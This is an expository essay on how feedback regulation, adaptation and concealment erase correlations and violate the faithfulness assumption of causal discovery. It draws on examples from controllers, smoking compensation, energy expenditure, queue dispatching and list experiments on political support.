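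Someone who adjusts their spending once a month may keep their savings steady through a gradual rise in rent but not through a sudden repair bill. In a log of their finances, savings would then be uncorrelated with rent and strongly correlated with repairs, even if the person tried equally hard to protect them from both.

### Why feedback does not need fine tuning

The sleeper and the thermostat in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* both respond directly to the disturbance. This removes the correlation only if the response exactly offsets the disturbance. If going to bed an hour earlier gained the sleeper only half an hour of sleep, the correlation between demands and sleep would change from 0 to −0.91.

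Feedback corrects such errors. If the output of Kennaway's controller were only half as effective, P would stay away from R for longer, and O would keep growing until it was twice as large. The correlation between P and D would roughly double, but only to about 0.09. The controller responds to whatever error remains, so the coefficients don't have to match. The argument that exact cancellation has probability zero therefore gives little reassurance here. Weinberger makes this point about homeostasis, the regulation of a quantity by feedback, and notes that even a pendulum with friction returns to rest after a push without any special choice of coefficients.

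A feedback controller also doesn't have to measure the disturbance. Kennaway calls it a common mistake to think that controllers work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to offset them. In the simulation where part of the disturbance was unmeasured, a device that perfectly offset only the measured part would have left P varying by 0.318, about seven times as much as the feedback controller did.

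A control system's output is easy to misread. Kennaway imagines a candle burning next to a thermostat. The thermostat warms up, the furnace turns down, and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed that the furnace burns less whenever the candle is lit might look for a candle sensor, but there isn't one. Similarly, an analyst who sees that someone orders more takeaway in weeks with many meetings may infer that they like takeaway after meetings. The person may only be keeping their evenings free, and might also order takeaway when something else takes up their time.

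### When arrows reverse at equilibrium

A system that has settled can have a different causal structure from one that is still adjusting. Weinberger shows this with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine spins a vertical shaft with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

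Weinberger represents the governor with a dynamic causal model, a graph that includes rates of change as separate variables. Some arrows link causes to simultaneous effects, while others, called integration links, link causes to later effects. For example, the engine's acceleration now helps determine its speed a moment later. Engine speed affects the angle of the arms, the angle affects the steam, and the difference between the force of the steam and the workload sets the acceleration.

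Weinberger derives the model for the engine at equilibrium by setting the rates of change to zero and working out again which variable determines which. An engine running at a constant speed must have just enough steam to match its load. The load therefore fixes the amount of steam, the steam fixes the angle of the arms, and the angle fixes the speed. This reverses the short-run relation, in which speed determines the angle.

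The faithfulness violation appears when the short-run graph is extended over a long period. A brief extra load changes the engine's speed at once, and a chain of arrows connects that load to the speed a hundred steps later. But by then the governor has restored the speed, so the later speed is independent of the brief load. A lasting change in load alters the speed at which the engine settles, so the governor removes only the effects of temporary disturbances.

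*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2023) studies perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds to a lasting change and then returns to its original value. Kennaway's controller does this, and so does a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water flows out faster at first. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain, until the outflow again equals the inflow. The settled outflow is independent of the size of the drain. Nobody set a target for the outflow, so a steady variable isn't always evidence of a goal.

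Discovery algorithms also get the direction of causation wrong in the bathtub example. Physically, depth determines pressure, which determines outflow. Once the bath has settled, however, the inflow fixes the outflow, the outflow and the drain fix the pressure, and the pressure fixes the depth. Blom and Mooij note that Denver Dash had earlier obtained a graph with this reversed order by running the PC algorithm on simulated data from the settled bath.

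They then looked for the same effect in a chain of proteins that carries signals inside cells. RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK. In their model, ERK also inhibits an earlier step, which closes a feedback loop. They simulated the chain with and without a drug that makes MEK less effective at activating ERK, and applied a simple discovery rule. The rule is to infer that X causes Y if the drug is related to X, X is related to Y, and the drug is independent of Y given X. Applying it led to the conclusion that MEK causes RAF, the reverse of the mechanism in the model.

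The reversal arises because the model assumes that cells remove active ERK at a constant rate, so MEK has to activate ERK at that same rate to keep it steady. When the drug makes MEK less effective, the feedback raises MEK until it compensates, and RAF rises to the level needed to support that much MEK. At equilibrium the drug therefore determines MEK, and MEK determines RAF.

The evidence from real cells is weaker. Blom and Mooij analyzed single-cell measurements by Karen Sachs and colleagues, a popular benchmark for discovery algorithms. The drug raised both RAF and MEK, which the feedback model predicts but a simple chain from RAF to MEK to ERK does not. But the discovery rule found no reversal, because RAF and the drug were still dependent given MEK. This dependence was much weaker than the one between MEK and the drug given RAF, as would be expected if adaptation were imperfect. MEK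 and ERK showed no detectable dependence, which neither model predicts. Other researchers have reported reversed arrows in protein data, and Blom and Mooij suggest that perfect adaptation or measurement error could explain them.

### Averaging over changing states

Correlations can also disappear without regulation. *When Dependence Disappears*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that this happens in nonlinear systems, where the effect of one variable on another depends on the state of the whole system. Its example is a population of predators and prey that alternates between collapse and recovery. Higher predator numbers are associated with slower prey growth in one phase and faster prey growth in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the pooled data show almost no relation between predator numbers and prey growth.

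In general, the dependence in the data is an average over the hidden states s, weighted by how often the system is in each one:

Pr(Y | X) = ∫ Pr(Y | X, s) dμ(s)

Here μ is the long-run distribution of states. Hunger could play the same role in a behavior log. The smell of food may draw a hungry person into a restaurant and put off someone who has just eaten. A log that didn't record hunger could then show little effect of smell on where people go.

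The paper argues that this kind of weakening does not depend on finely tuned parameters. That is true of a modest weakening, but a near-zero correlation requires the effects in different phases to nearly cancel. If an effect has strength β in one phase and −β in the other, and the phases take up 70 and 30 percent of the time, the average effect is 0.4β, which is often easy to detect. At 51 and 49 percent, it is 0.02β. A controller pushes the correlation toward zero by responding to errors, but here something else would have to keep the phases in balance. The paper accepts that exact independence is rare and bases its argument on dependences too weak to detect in a finite sample.

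It also proves that in a strongly mixing system, one that gradually loses all trace of its starting state, the dependence between X now and Y later approaches zero as the delay grows. The result does not cover short delays, where most effects of interest would appear.

### Does the right time scale solve the problem?

Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness can be applied to control systems. Weinberger disagrees that homeostasis poses this problem. On his account, a dynamic model is correct while a system is still adjusting and an equilibrium model is correct once it has settled, so the violation appears only when someone applies the dynamic model to the settled system. He would say that turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature.

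One of Kennaway's simulations, in which the reference value varies along with the disturbance, offers a way to compare these views. Over periods much longer than a hundredth of a second, P nearly equals R, and O nearly equals R − D. This suggests an equilibrium graph with arrows from R to P, from R to O and from D to O. The simulated correlations fit this graph well: 0.998 between P and R, 0.717 between O and R, −0.718 between O and D, and −0.031 between P and D. The graph also gives correct predictions about the effects of changing the disturbance. For a heated house, it implies that colder weather will raise fuel use and leave the room as warm as before.

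But the graph has no arrow from O to P, so it also implies that the room would stay warm if the furnace broke. Predicting what would happen then requires the dynamic model, and learning that model from data requires much more frequent measurements. In Kennaway's simulation with a constant reference value, P is perfectly correlated with the rate at which O changes. An analyst could find this relation from measurements taken every thousandth of a second, but not from measurements taken every second. Kennaway criticizes the advice, given for one method of discovering dynamic systems, to sample slowly enough for temporary effects to die out, because those effects are the only evidence of how the controller works.

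Weinberger is therefore right that a suitable model can describe a regulated system correctly, but this doesn't show that anyone can learn the model from the available data. He acknowledges that nobody has systematically worked out what dynamic causal models imply about probabilities. His equilibrium model of the governor also violates faithfulness in another way, because its variables determine one another exactly, though he expects analysts to notice this. The equilibrium graph leaves out too much for preference inference, because it can predict what a person will do when circumstances change but not what would happen to them if they couldn't respond, which is often why they respond.

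### Would the data give a warning?

Zhang and Spirtes treat homeostasis as a detectable violation of faithfulness, meaning that no causal graph fits the data. Kennaway objects that data from his controllers do fit some causal graph, but never the true one.

The two sides have different data in mind. As Weinberger describes it, Zhang and Spirtes's model follows a furnace and a room through many time steps. Each step depends on the one before, but the final temperature is independent of whether the furnace was on at the start. As with the dog bite in the last section, no graph fits a chain in which every link is correlated but the two ends are independent. Weinberger finds the model odd as an account of a thermostat, because in it the temperature has no effect on the thermostat. Still, the model shows that detailed records over time can reveal a violation.

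Kennaway's correlations come from simultaneous measurements of all the variables, with no information about order. Whether an analyst can detect a problem from such data depends on how much of the disturbance they measure and how large the sample is. If the record of O, P and D is complete and the sample is large enough to detect the correlation of 0.043, the only independence is between O and P. The data then fit O → D ← P perfectly. For a house, this would mean that the furnace and the room temperature cause the weather, an error the analyst could recognize from common sense but not from the statistics.

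With a smaller sample, P appears independent of both O and D. But O and P are still perfectly correlated given D, because P = O + D. No loop-free graph fits this combination, so Zhang and Spirtes are right that a careful analyst could detect the problem in this case, and Kennaway's claim that the data always fit some graph is too strong.

When part of the disturbance is unmeasured, the correlation between O and P given the measured part is a weaker warning of a faithfulness violation. In Kennaway's run, this correlation was about 0.13, and a controller ten times as fast would reduce it to about 0.013. Once it is too small to detect, the data fit a graph in which the weather is linked to the furnace and the room temperature is connected to nothing. An analyst who used this graph to infer what the occupants want would conclude that their heating is unrelated to the room temperature.

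## Regulation measured in people and organizations

Kennaway's controllers are simulations. To find out how well people and organizations hold things steady, researchers have to measure a disturbance, the quantity it should affect and, if possible, the response in between. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of smoking.

### Nicotine

In the US Federal Trade Commission's test method, a machine smokes each brand of cigarette by taking a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute. The nicotine it collects is the brand's yield, which ranges from less than 0.1 to nearly 2 milligrams per cigarette. If everyone smoked like the machine, people would absorb more than ten times as much nicotine from the strongest brands as from the weakest.

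Researchers estimate how much nicotine smokers absorb by measuring cotinine, the main substance the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine has a half-life of about 16 hours, compared with two hours for nicotine, so a single sample reflects daily intake fairly well. Benowitz's *Biomarkers of Cigarette Smoking* describes a 1983 study of 272 smokers who wanted to quit. The correlation between yield and cotinine was 0.15 in afternoon samples from one group and 0.06 in morning samples from another, and neither was statistically significant. Cotinine differed by only 5 to 10 percent between the lowest-yield and highest-yield brands.

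This is possible because low-yield cigarettes don't contain less nicotine. In the 1983 data, the amount in the tobacco was unrelated to the yield. Light cigarettes have ventilation holes that reduce what the machine collects, and smokers can get around them. According to *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential*, they take larger puffs, smoke more cigarettes or block the holes. Yield therefore affects intake by two paths:

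Yield → Nicotine absorbed

Yield → Smoking intensity → Nicotine absorbed

A higher nicotine yield directly raises a smoker's intake, but it also lowers intake indirectly because people smoke stronger cigarettes less intensely. If intensity is the amount a smoker extracts relative to the machine, then intake is yield times intensity, and the two effects cancel if halving the yield doubles the intensity. Smokers can extract that much more. When researchers allowed ten people only one or two cigarettes for a whole day, the smokers absorbed 2.3 milligrams of nicotine from each, more than twice the usual amount.

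The cancellation is only approximate, however. Of the ten studies Benowitz tabulates, eight report correlations of 0.06 to 0.37 between yield and nicotine or cotinine. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 with 80 percent power takes about 350 people, but each group in the 1983 study had fewer than 140. A study of 865 smokers recruited in shopping malls found a significant correlation of 0.23 between yield and cotinine. The 1983 result is therefore a near-violation of faithfulness, and a larger sample could reveal the weak correlation.

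One of the ten studies conflicts with the rest. Byrd and colleagues collected all the urine that 33 volunteers passed in 24 hours, and found a correlation of 0.79 between yield and nicotine absorbed per cigarette. Benowitz doubts that these volunteers were typical. Those who smoked the weakest brands absorbed 9 milligrams a day, while much larger groups smoking similar brands absorbed about 15 or 16.

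A weak correlation between yield and cotinine wouldn't prove compensation. People differ in how many cigarettes they smoke and how their bodies process nicotine, and this variation would weaken the correlation even if everyone puffed like the machine. Jarvis and colleagues found that cotinine varied widely among people whose cigarettes had the same yield. The size of the difference in cotinine between brands is better evidence, since without compensation a tenfold difference in yield should produce roughly a tenfold difference in cotinine.

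Hecht, Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens by Smokers of Regular, Light, and Ultralight Cigarettes*, compared 175 smokers of the three types. Machine-measured tar was about three times as high in regular cigarettes as in ultralights, but the three groups had nearly the same average levels of cotinine and of two substances that indicate exposure to lung carcinogens. However, the smokers had chosen their own brands. If heavily dependent smokers prefer light cigarettes because they worry about their health, the groups could look alike even if nobody changed how they smoked.

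Switching experiments avoid this problem. Stitzer and a colleague had ten smokers of high-yield cigarettes try five brands in random order for five days each. Their cotinine was much lower on the weakest brand (0.1 milligrams) than on their usual one. *The Effects of Immediate vs Gradual Reduction in Nicotine Content of Cigarettes* describes another study, in which smokers switched to commercial brands with lower yields. Their cotinine hardly changed as the yield dropped from 0.9 to 0.4 milligrams but fell significantly at 0.1, most likely because the filters had too much ventilation for smokers to overcome.

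Regulation seems to have been weaker in a Japanese study, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake as expected*. The table compares its results with those of Hecht and Stitzer.

| Comparison | Difference in yield | Difference in cotinine |
|---|---|---|
| Hecht and colleagues, regular and ultralight | 69% lower (tar) | 6% lower, not significant |
| Stitzer, usual brand and 0.1 mg | 90% lower | 40% lower |
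| Japanese men, 1.1 mg and 0.5 mg | 55% lower | 24% lower |
| Japanese men, 1.1 mg and 0.1 mg | 91% lower | 47% lower |

Even smokers of the weakest brands compensated a great deal. Benowitz reports that American smokers of brands with machine-measured nicotine below 0.2 milligrams had about a third less cotinine than other smokers, but still took in about 16 milligrams of nicotine a day. They would have needed 160 cigarettes a day to get that much if each had delivered the 0.1 milligrams measured by machine.

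Compensation largely disappears when manufacturers remove most of the nicotine from the tobacco itself. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, a six-week experiment, people given cigarettes with very little nicotine smoked fewer than those given ordinary ones. They absorbed less nicotine, and neither their total puff volume nor the carbon monoxide in their breath rose significantly. Kennaway's simple controller would have kept increasing its output as long as the error lasted. Smokers may stop compensating when extra effort gains them little, so a model fitted to their response to light cigarettes would wrongly predict compensation here.

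In smoking, the disturbance and the controlled variable are nearly uncorrelated over the ordinary range of brands but are correlated at the lowest yields. An analyst with records only from the ordinary range could easily conclude that the filter does not affect nicotine intake.

### Energy use

The runner in the first section made up for exercise by eating more. Some researchers think the body also makes up for it by using less energy on other things. On this constrained view, an extra 300 kilocalories of activity raises total energy expenditure by less than 300, or not at all. On the older, additive view, the total is the sum of what the body uses at rest, in activity and in digesting food, so the same activity raises it by about 300.

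The constrained view gained support in 2012, when Pontzer and colleagues compared 30 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania with 239 Americans. The two groups used about the same amount of energy for their body size, though the Hadza were roughly ten times as active. If that held everywhere, activity and total energy expenditure would be uncorrelated across populations.

Pontzer, Durazo-Arvizu and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained Total Energy Expenditure and Metabolic Adaptation to Physical Activity in Adult Humans*, then compared 332 individual adults in Ghana, South Africa, the Seychelles, Jamaica and the United States. Participants wore motion sensors and drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen in water, and the oxygen in both water and carbon dioxide, so the difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces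 and therefore how much energy they use.

Adjusted for body size, age, sex and location, energy expenditure rose with activity up to about 230 sensor counts per minute and then leveled off. Among the 92 people above that point, each extra count per minute was associated with 0.21 more kilocalories a day (standard error 0.35), an increase indistinguishable from zero.

But it is also hard to distinguish from no leveling off at all. The 95 percent range for that slope runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, and a straight line through the whole sample has a slope of about 0.9. The turning point could lie anywhere from 44 to 428 counts, and the bent line explained 9 percent of the variation, compared with 7 percent for the straight one. That 7 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.26, so even one of the main studies supporting constraint shows a correlation that about 110 people would be enough to detect.

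The correlation between physical activity and total energy expenditure was stronger in a study of 75 adults by Howard and colleagues (2025), *Physical activity is directly associated with total energy expenditure*. Participants ranged from sedentary people to ultra-endurance runners, and a straight line fitted the data best. Activity explained about 35 percent of the variation in expenditure, a correlation of 0.59. Part of the difference from Pontzer's result may come from this wide range, since including very active people raises a correlation even if each unit of activity uses the same amount of energy. Howard and colleagues also looked for signs that active bodies save energy by reducing immune, reproductive or thyroid function, and found none after correcting for the number of tests.

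In *Longitudinal and cross-sectional evidence that daily resting and activity energy expenditures are independent*, Yegian, Pachus and colleagues (2026) had twelve adults spend ten days being active and ten days avoiding activity, about two months apart. In the active period, the adults used an estimated 248 more kilocalories a day on activity, and their total energy expenditure was 272 kilocalories a day higher. Their resting expenditure was 24 kilocalories a day higher, a difference well within chance variation.

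Twelve people are too few to settle whether resting expenditure falls to offset part of the extra activity. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent range for the change in resting expenditure of about −88 to +136 kilocalories. That range excludes full compensation but includes a fall of 69 kilocalories, which would be 28 percent of the extra activity. In *Energy compensation and adiposity in humans*, Careau and colleagues estimated the same share from records of 1,754 adults. Ten days may also be too short for the body to adapt.

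Yegian's comparison of 268 other adults is more informative about partial compensation. People who used an extra 100 kilocalories on activity used 1.2 fewer at rest, with a 95 percent range from 5.7 fewer to 3.3 more.

Why would Careau's larger data set show compensation if there is little or none? One possibility is measurement error. Researchers often calculate activity expenditure by subtracting resting expenditure from the total, after an allowance for digestion. Suppose true resting expenditure R and activity expenditure A are unrelated, but the measurement of R has an error e. The measured resting value is R + e, and the calculated activity value is A − e. Ignoring errors in the total, the slope of one on the other is

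−var(e) / (var(A) + var(e)).

If e typically varies by 160 kilocalories and A by 300, the slope is −0.22. The body would appear to save 22 kilocalories at rest for every 100 it uses in activity, even though it saves none. An error of 160 kilocalories is realistic, since Yegian and colleagues note that resting measurements vary by about 10 percent from day to day and with how researchers take them. Error may not have produced Careau's result, but the result can't establish compensation while error remains a plausible explanation.

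Exercise trials give the constrained view better support. In *The evidence for constrained total energy expenditure in humans and other animals*, Pontzer and Trexler (2026) found that aerobic exercise programs raised total expenditure by only about 30 percent of what the additive view predicts. Yegian and colleagues object that this method can exaggerate compensation when a program hardly changes activity, and that it doesn't show whether metabolism slowed or people moved less during the rest of the day.

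The evidence suggests that people compensate for exercise at least partly by moving less at other times. *No evidence for metabolic adaptation during exercise-related energy compensation* (2024) reports on a 24-week randomized trial in which 48 percent of participants increased their energy use by less than their exercise should have added, with an average shortfall of 308 kilocalories a day. These participants showed no more metabolic slowdown than the others.

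Even when people who exercise move less at other times, regulation need not be the cause. An hour at the gym replaces an hour of something else, which also used energy. *Physical activity substitution* models this effect and finds that a small dose of exercise raised expenditure by 38 percent of what would be expected if exercise simply added to existing expenditure, and a larger dose by 73 percent. The model has no mechanism that keeps expenditure near a target. Not all trials find a shortfall, either. *Testing the activitystat hypothesis* reports a six-week randomized trial of 129 inactive adults, in which those who exercised did not compensate by moving less at other times or by using less energy at rest.

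Food supply may explain some of the disagreement. Pontzer and Trexler found more compensation when people combined exercise with a restricted diet, and compensation of about 100 percent in animal experiments, which often limit food. Howard said in Virginia Tech's *Physical activity increases total daily energy use, study shows* (2025) that her team studied people who were eating enough, and that apparent compensation under extreme conditions might reflect too little food. A log could therefore satisfy faithfulness when it comes from a well-fed population but not when the population is underfed.

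Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive or Constrained?*, judged the evidence insufficient to fully support either the additive or the constrained model. The newer studies make a large metabolic saving in well-fed people less likely, but they don't explain every shortfall in the trials. An analyst who assumes that the body holds its energy use to a fixed budget may be assuming a controller that doesn't exist.

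### Queues in managed services

Organizations regulate too, and their rules are often written down, which makes it possible to prove what happens to the data. Xu and Mendelson (2024), in *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data*, study a dispatcher who sends each new job to one of several servers, such as computers in a data center or doctors in an emergency department. The dispatcher always chooses the server with the shortest queue. If one server slows down, a manager might expect it to have the longest average queue.

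The slow server's queue grows at first, but the dispatcher then sends it fewer jobs, and the queue shrinks back toward the length of the others. Slowness lengthens the queue directly and shortens it by diverting work, and the two effects nearly cancel when queues are compared across servers. Xu and Mendelson call this "adaptive information erasure."

Some tests for identifying a slow server provably fail when the system is close to capacity. In these tests, the manager summarizes each server's queue by its average, or by one of many other statistics calculated from that queue alone, and flags a server only if its figure exceeds all the others by a fixed percentage. As the workload approaches capacity, the chance of correctly identifying the slow server falls to zero for any fixed number of observations and however severe the slowdown, provided the system can still keep up with its work.

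The dispatcher's choices still reveal the slow server. Suppose one of ten servers drops to 40 percent of its normal speed. Near full capacity, it receives 0.4/9.4, or about 4 percent, of the jobs, while each healthy server receives about 11 percent. Even without a record of the choices, the manager can find the slow server by using the queue lengths at each moment to work out where the next job would go, then counting how often each server would get it. In a simulation with 30 servers at 95 percent load, these counts made a slowdown easy to see, while the average queue lengths were too noisy to show it.

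The dispatcher evens out the queues but does not hold total congestion at a reference value. If ten servers receive nine jobs in the time that each can finish one, they run at 90 percent of capacity. If one server then drops to 40 percent speed, the same work takes up about 96 percent of the remaining capacity, so waits grow at every server. Slowdown therefore remains correlated with total congestion, even though a server's speed becomes independent of its queue length relative to the others.

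These results come from proofs and simulations, not hospital or data center records, but Xu and Mendelson suggest how the same thing could happen in practice. Crowded emergency departments often divert ambulances to less crowded ones nearby. A well-run department may then fill up with patients diverted from a badly run one, and the two can look equally congested. Paying hospitals according to their waiting times would risk penalizing the better one for taking the extra patients, so the number of diversions would be a fairer measure of performance.

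### How exact the violations are

None of these cases is an exact faithfulness violation under ordinary conditions. In the queues, independence is exact only in the limit of full capacity. The smoking data show near-violations, with correlations that samples of about a hundred can miss but samples of several hundred can detect. In well-fed people, activity and total energy expenditure are clearly correlated, though researchers disagree about how strongly.

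Three cases can't show how common each outcome is, especially since researchers studied them because they suspected compensation. The cases do suggest that near-violations are a more realistic concern than exact ones, and that the strength of a near-violation depends on the range of conditions in the log. For example, smokers can compensate for a moderately ventilated filter but not a heavily ventilated one, and a dispatcher hides a slow server best when the system is busy.

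A missing correlation is weak evidence of regulation, because noise can hide an effect and one activity can displace another without any controller. Regulation is more plausible when the compensating action changes with the disturbance, as when smokers puff harder on light cigarettes or a dispatcher sends fewer jobs to a slow server. A log that records only the steady quantity does not contain this evidence.

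## Concealment: hidden and falsified preferences

Some people deliberately hide their preferences, unlike the smokers and dispatchers in the last section, who removed correlations without trying to hide anything. Someone who dislikes their government can hide that view in three ways when a pollster calls.

- **Giving the safe answer.** They say they support the government. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification, which means expressing in public a preference that differs from the one held in private.
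- **Masking at random.** They toss a coin and let it decide whether they tell the truth.
- **Staying out of the record.** They refuse to answer.

Random masking is usually a measurement problem, and it violates faithfulness only when it uses a fair coin. Staying out of the record is usually a missing-data problem. Safe answers can violate faithfulness when some groups give them more often than others, because the effect of fear on the recorded answers can then cancel the effect of a real difference in opinion.

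### Masking at random

Let T be a person's true view, with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and let R be the recorded answer. Suppose each answer gets flipped with probability *q*. The average of R is then *q* among opponents and 1 − *q* among supporters, a difference of 1 − 2*q*. For any variable X that has nothing to do with the flipping,

cov(X, R) = (1 − 2*q*) cov(X, T).

The table shows the effect on a variable whose correlation with the true view is 0.3, in a population where half the people support the government.

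| Chance of a flipped answer | Remaining correlation | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | about 85 |
| 10% | 0.24 | about 130 |
| 25% | 0.15 | about 350 |
| 40% | 0.06 | about 2,200 |
| 45% | 0.03 | about 8,700 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Some researchers add this noise on purpose. In randomized response, a survey method from 1965, a chance device sometimes changes the answer, so a "yes" no longer proves anything about the person who gave it. *Causal Discovery Under Local Privacy* (Binkyte, Pinzón and colleagues, 2023) describes a modern version, adopted by companies such as Google and Apple, that adds the noise before the company receives the data. A parameter ε sets how much the data can reveal. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of flipping an answer is *q* = 1/(1 + e^ε), so ε = 1 flips 27 percent of answers and shrinks covariances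 to 46 percent of their true size. An analyst who knows *q* can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 1 − 2*q*, but *q* is unknown when people mask their answers on their own.

Binkyte and colleagues tested nine causal discovery algorithms, including PC, on data with two kinds of noise. When the noise replaced a value with any other value at random, the algorithms did worse as the noise increased. When it favored nearby values, a high value usually stayed high, so in the larger data sets the algorithms did almost as well as on the original data. Someone who shifts their reported age by a year or two therefore does little to hide what correlates with age.

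### Masking with a fair coin

When *q* is exactly one half, the record contains no information about the person's view. Imagine a reader who tosses a coin every morning. On heads she buys the newspaper she prefers, and on tails she buys the other one. If half of all readers prefer each paper and all of them do this, four cases are equally common:

| Prefers | Coin | Buys |
|---|---|---|
| Left paper | heads | Left paper |
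| Left paper | tails | Right paper |
| Right paper | heads | Right paper |
| Right paper | tails | Left paper |

Programmers call this relation XOR, for "exclusive or." Every pair of columns is independent. Among people who buy the left paper, for example, half prefer it and half don't. But any two columns together determine the third.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) uses XOR to show how adjacency-faithfulness can fail. When a purchase is the XOR of an evenly split preference and a fair coin flip, both directly cause the purchase, but neither is correlated with it. The PC algorithm would therefore delete all three edges between these variables.

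No paths cancel here, since preference affects the purchase through only one route. The effect is strong every day, but it runs in opposite directions on heads days and tails days. The violation is also detectable, unlike the sleeper's. A graph with no arrows implies that all three variables are jointly independent, and a joint test would show that they aren't. Some algorithms look for such patterns. But as Marx and colleagues point out, the pattern doesn't show which of the three variables is the effect. A graph in which the coin and the purchase cause the preference fits equally well.

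All of this requires a record of the coin, which a newsagent's sales log would not contain. Without the coin in the graph, changing someone's preference does not change the probability of either purchase, so the log carries no information about what readers prefer. By the definition of an arrow in the first section, there is then no arrow from preference to purchase and no faithfulness violation.

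### When some people are more afraid than others

Suppose 80 percent of group A supports a policy, and everyone in A answers honestly. In group B, 60 percent supports it, and half of the opponents lie. Out of every 100 people:

| | Support it | Oppose it and admit it | Oppose it and claim to support it | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Group B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

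Group and reported view are independent, although group membership affects the report by two routes:

Group → Private view → Reported view

Group → Fear → Reported view

Belonging to B lowers reported support for the policy by 20 points through private views and raises it by 20 points through fear. The two paths cancel, so reported support is independent of group membership even though membership affects it, which violates faithfulness. A quarter of the people in B who claim to support the policy actually oppose it, but an analyst with only the reports would conclude that the two groups feel the same way about it.

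Measuring people's private views but not their fear would not expose the error. The three remaining variables form a triangle, but the data also perfectly fit Group → Private view ← Reported view, which would mean that people's public statements shape their private opinions and that group membership has no effect on what they say.

The balance is exact only if half of B's opponents lie. If 45 percent lie, B reports 78 percent support, and detecting the two-point gap takes about 6,500 people in each group. If all of them lie, B reports 100 percent and looks like the more supportive group. Normally nothing would keep the lying at the balancing point, but an official who had to deliver 80 percent approval in every district could keep it there by increasing the pressure wherever reports fell short. That official would act as a feedback controller, like the ones in Kennaway's simulations.

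### Behavior kept out of the record

Missing answers don't bias inference if they are missing purely by chance. They are a bigger problem when the answer itself affects whether it is missing, which *Identification of Causal Structure in the Presence of Missing Data* (2023) calls self-masking.

Suppose half of state employees and half of everyone else support a policy, so job and opinion are unrelated. If half of the opponents with state jobs refuse to answer, recorded support will be 67 percent among state employees and 50 percent among others. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data* (2018) describes this error in a modified PC algorithm, which adds a false link between two variables when both affect whether one of them is missing. In linear models with normally distributed noise, the algorithm avoids this error if whether a value is missing depends only on the value itself.

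An analyst who uses only completed answers conditions on whether people answered, which is a collider between job and opinion. A graph that includes this variable implies the false correlation, so the correlation is not a faithfulness violation.

Silence can cancel a real difference, just as lying can. If 25 of the 40 opponents per 100 people in group B refuse to answer, 60 of the remaining 75 support the policy, which is again 80 percent. A survey shows how many people refused, but a behavior log usually doesn't show that anything is missing when someone reads a page on a borrowed phone.

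People who refuse to answer a survey question aren't always hiding something. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) reviews four studies of Chinese surveys. Richer, better educated and urban people refused to answer sensitive questions less often but tended to falsify their answers more. Poorer and less educated people may have refused because they found the questions hard to understand.

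### The list experiment

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to admit it. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used one in Russia in January 2015, as they explain in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023).

1. They randomly divided a national sample into two groups.
2. They showed one group the names of three politicians and asked how many of them, but not which ones, each person supported. The average was 1.11.
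3. They showed the other group the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. The average was 1.92.
4. They subtracted one average from the other. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81 percent supported Putin.

Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should support the first three politicians equally often, so the difference should come from support for Putin. This assumes that people count honestly and that a longer list doesn't change how they count the other names. The method also fails to hide the views of anyone who supports all four politicians or none of them, since their count reveals whether they support Putin.

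The list method gives respondents more privacy but makes estimates less precise. When asked directly, 86 percent said they supported Putin, with a 95 percent range of 85 to 88. The list estimate was five points lower, with a range of 70 to 91. The difference was not statistically significant, so Frye and colleagues concluded at the time that most of Putin's support was sincere.

### Russia

The gap was larger when Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with list estimates 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. Russia had become more repressive, so growing fear was an obvious explanation. But the researchers also ran placebo lists, which ask about people Russians could safely praise or criticize, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

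| Person | Date | Direct | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin (list of historical leaders) | June 2021 | 69% | 48% | 21 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Grudinin, a Communist politician | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny, an opposition leader | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin (list of statements) | June 2022 | 84% | 55% | 29 |
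| Castro (list of statements) | June 2022 | 54% | 23% | 31 |

Few Russians would fear admitting that they dislike Castro, so the placebo gaps suggest that people undercount when a list gets longer, an effect called artificial deflation. If it lowers the estimate for Putin as much as those for Castro and Brezhnev, it accounts for nearly all of the Putin gap.

Frye and colleagues don't claim a firm answer. If fear explained Putin's gap, Russians would also have to feel pressure to praise Castro and Brezhnev, but feel free to say what they think of Navalny, whom the state had just jailed. They find it more plausible that Putin is about as popular as polls suggest. In that case, deflation should have lowered Navalny's list estimate too, so his true support would be well above 22 percent. They also consider it possible that deflation differs between politicians, in which case the lists can't establish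 anyone's popularity.

### China

Two online surveys in China, in June and November 2020, each asked about 2,000 people the same questions directly and through lists. In June, 94 percent supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70 percent by the list estimate. The share who thought the government worked for the people was 91 percent when asked directly and about 65 percent by list, and the share who thought China's system of government was best was 86 percent when asked directly and just over 50 percent by list.

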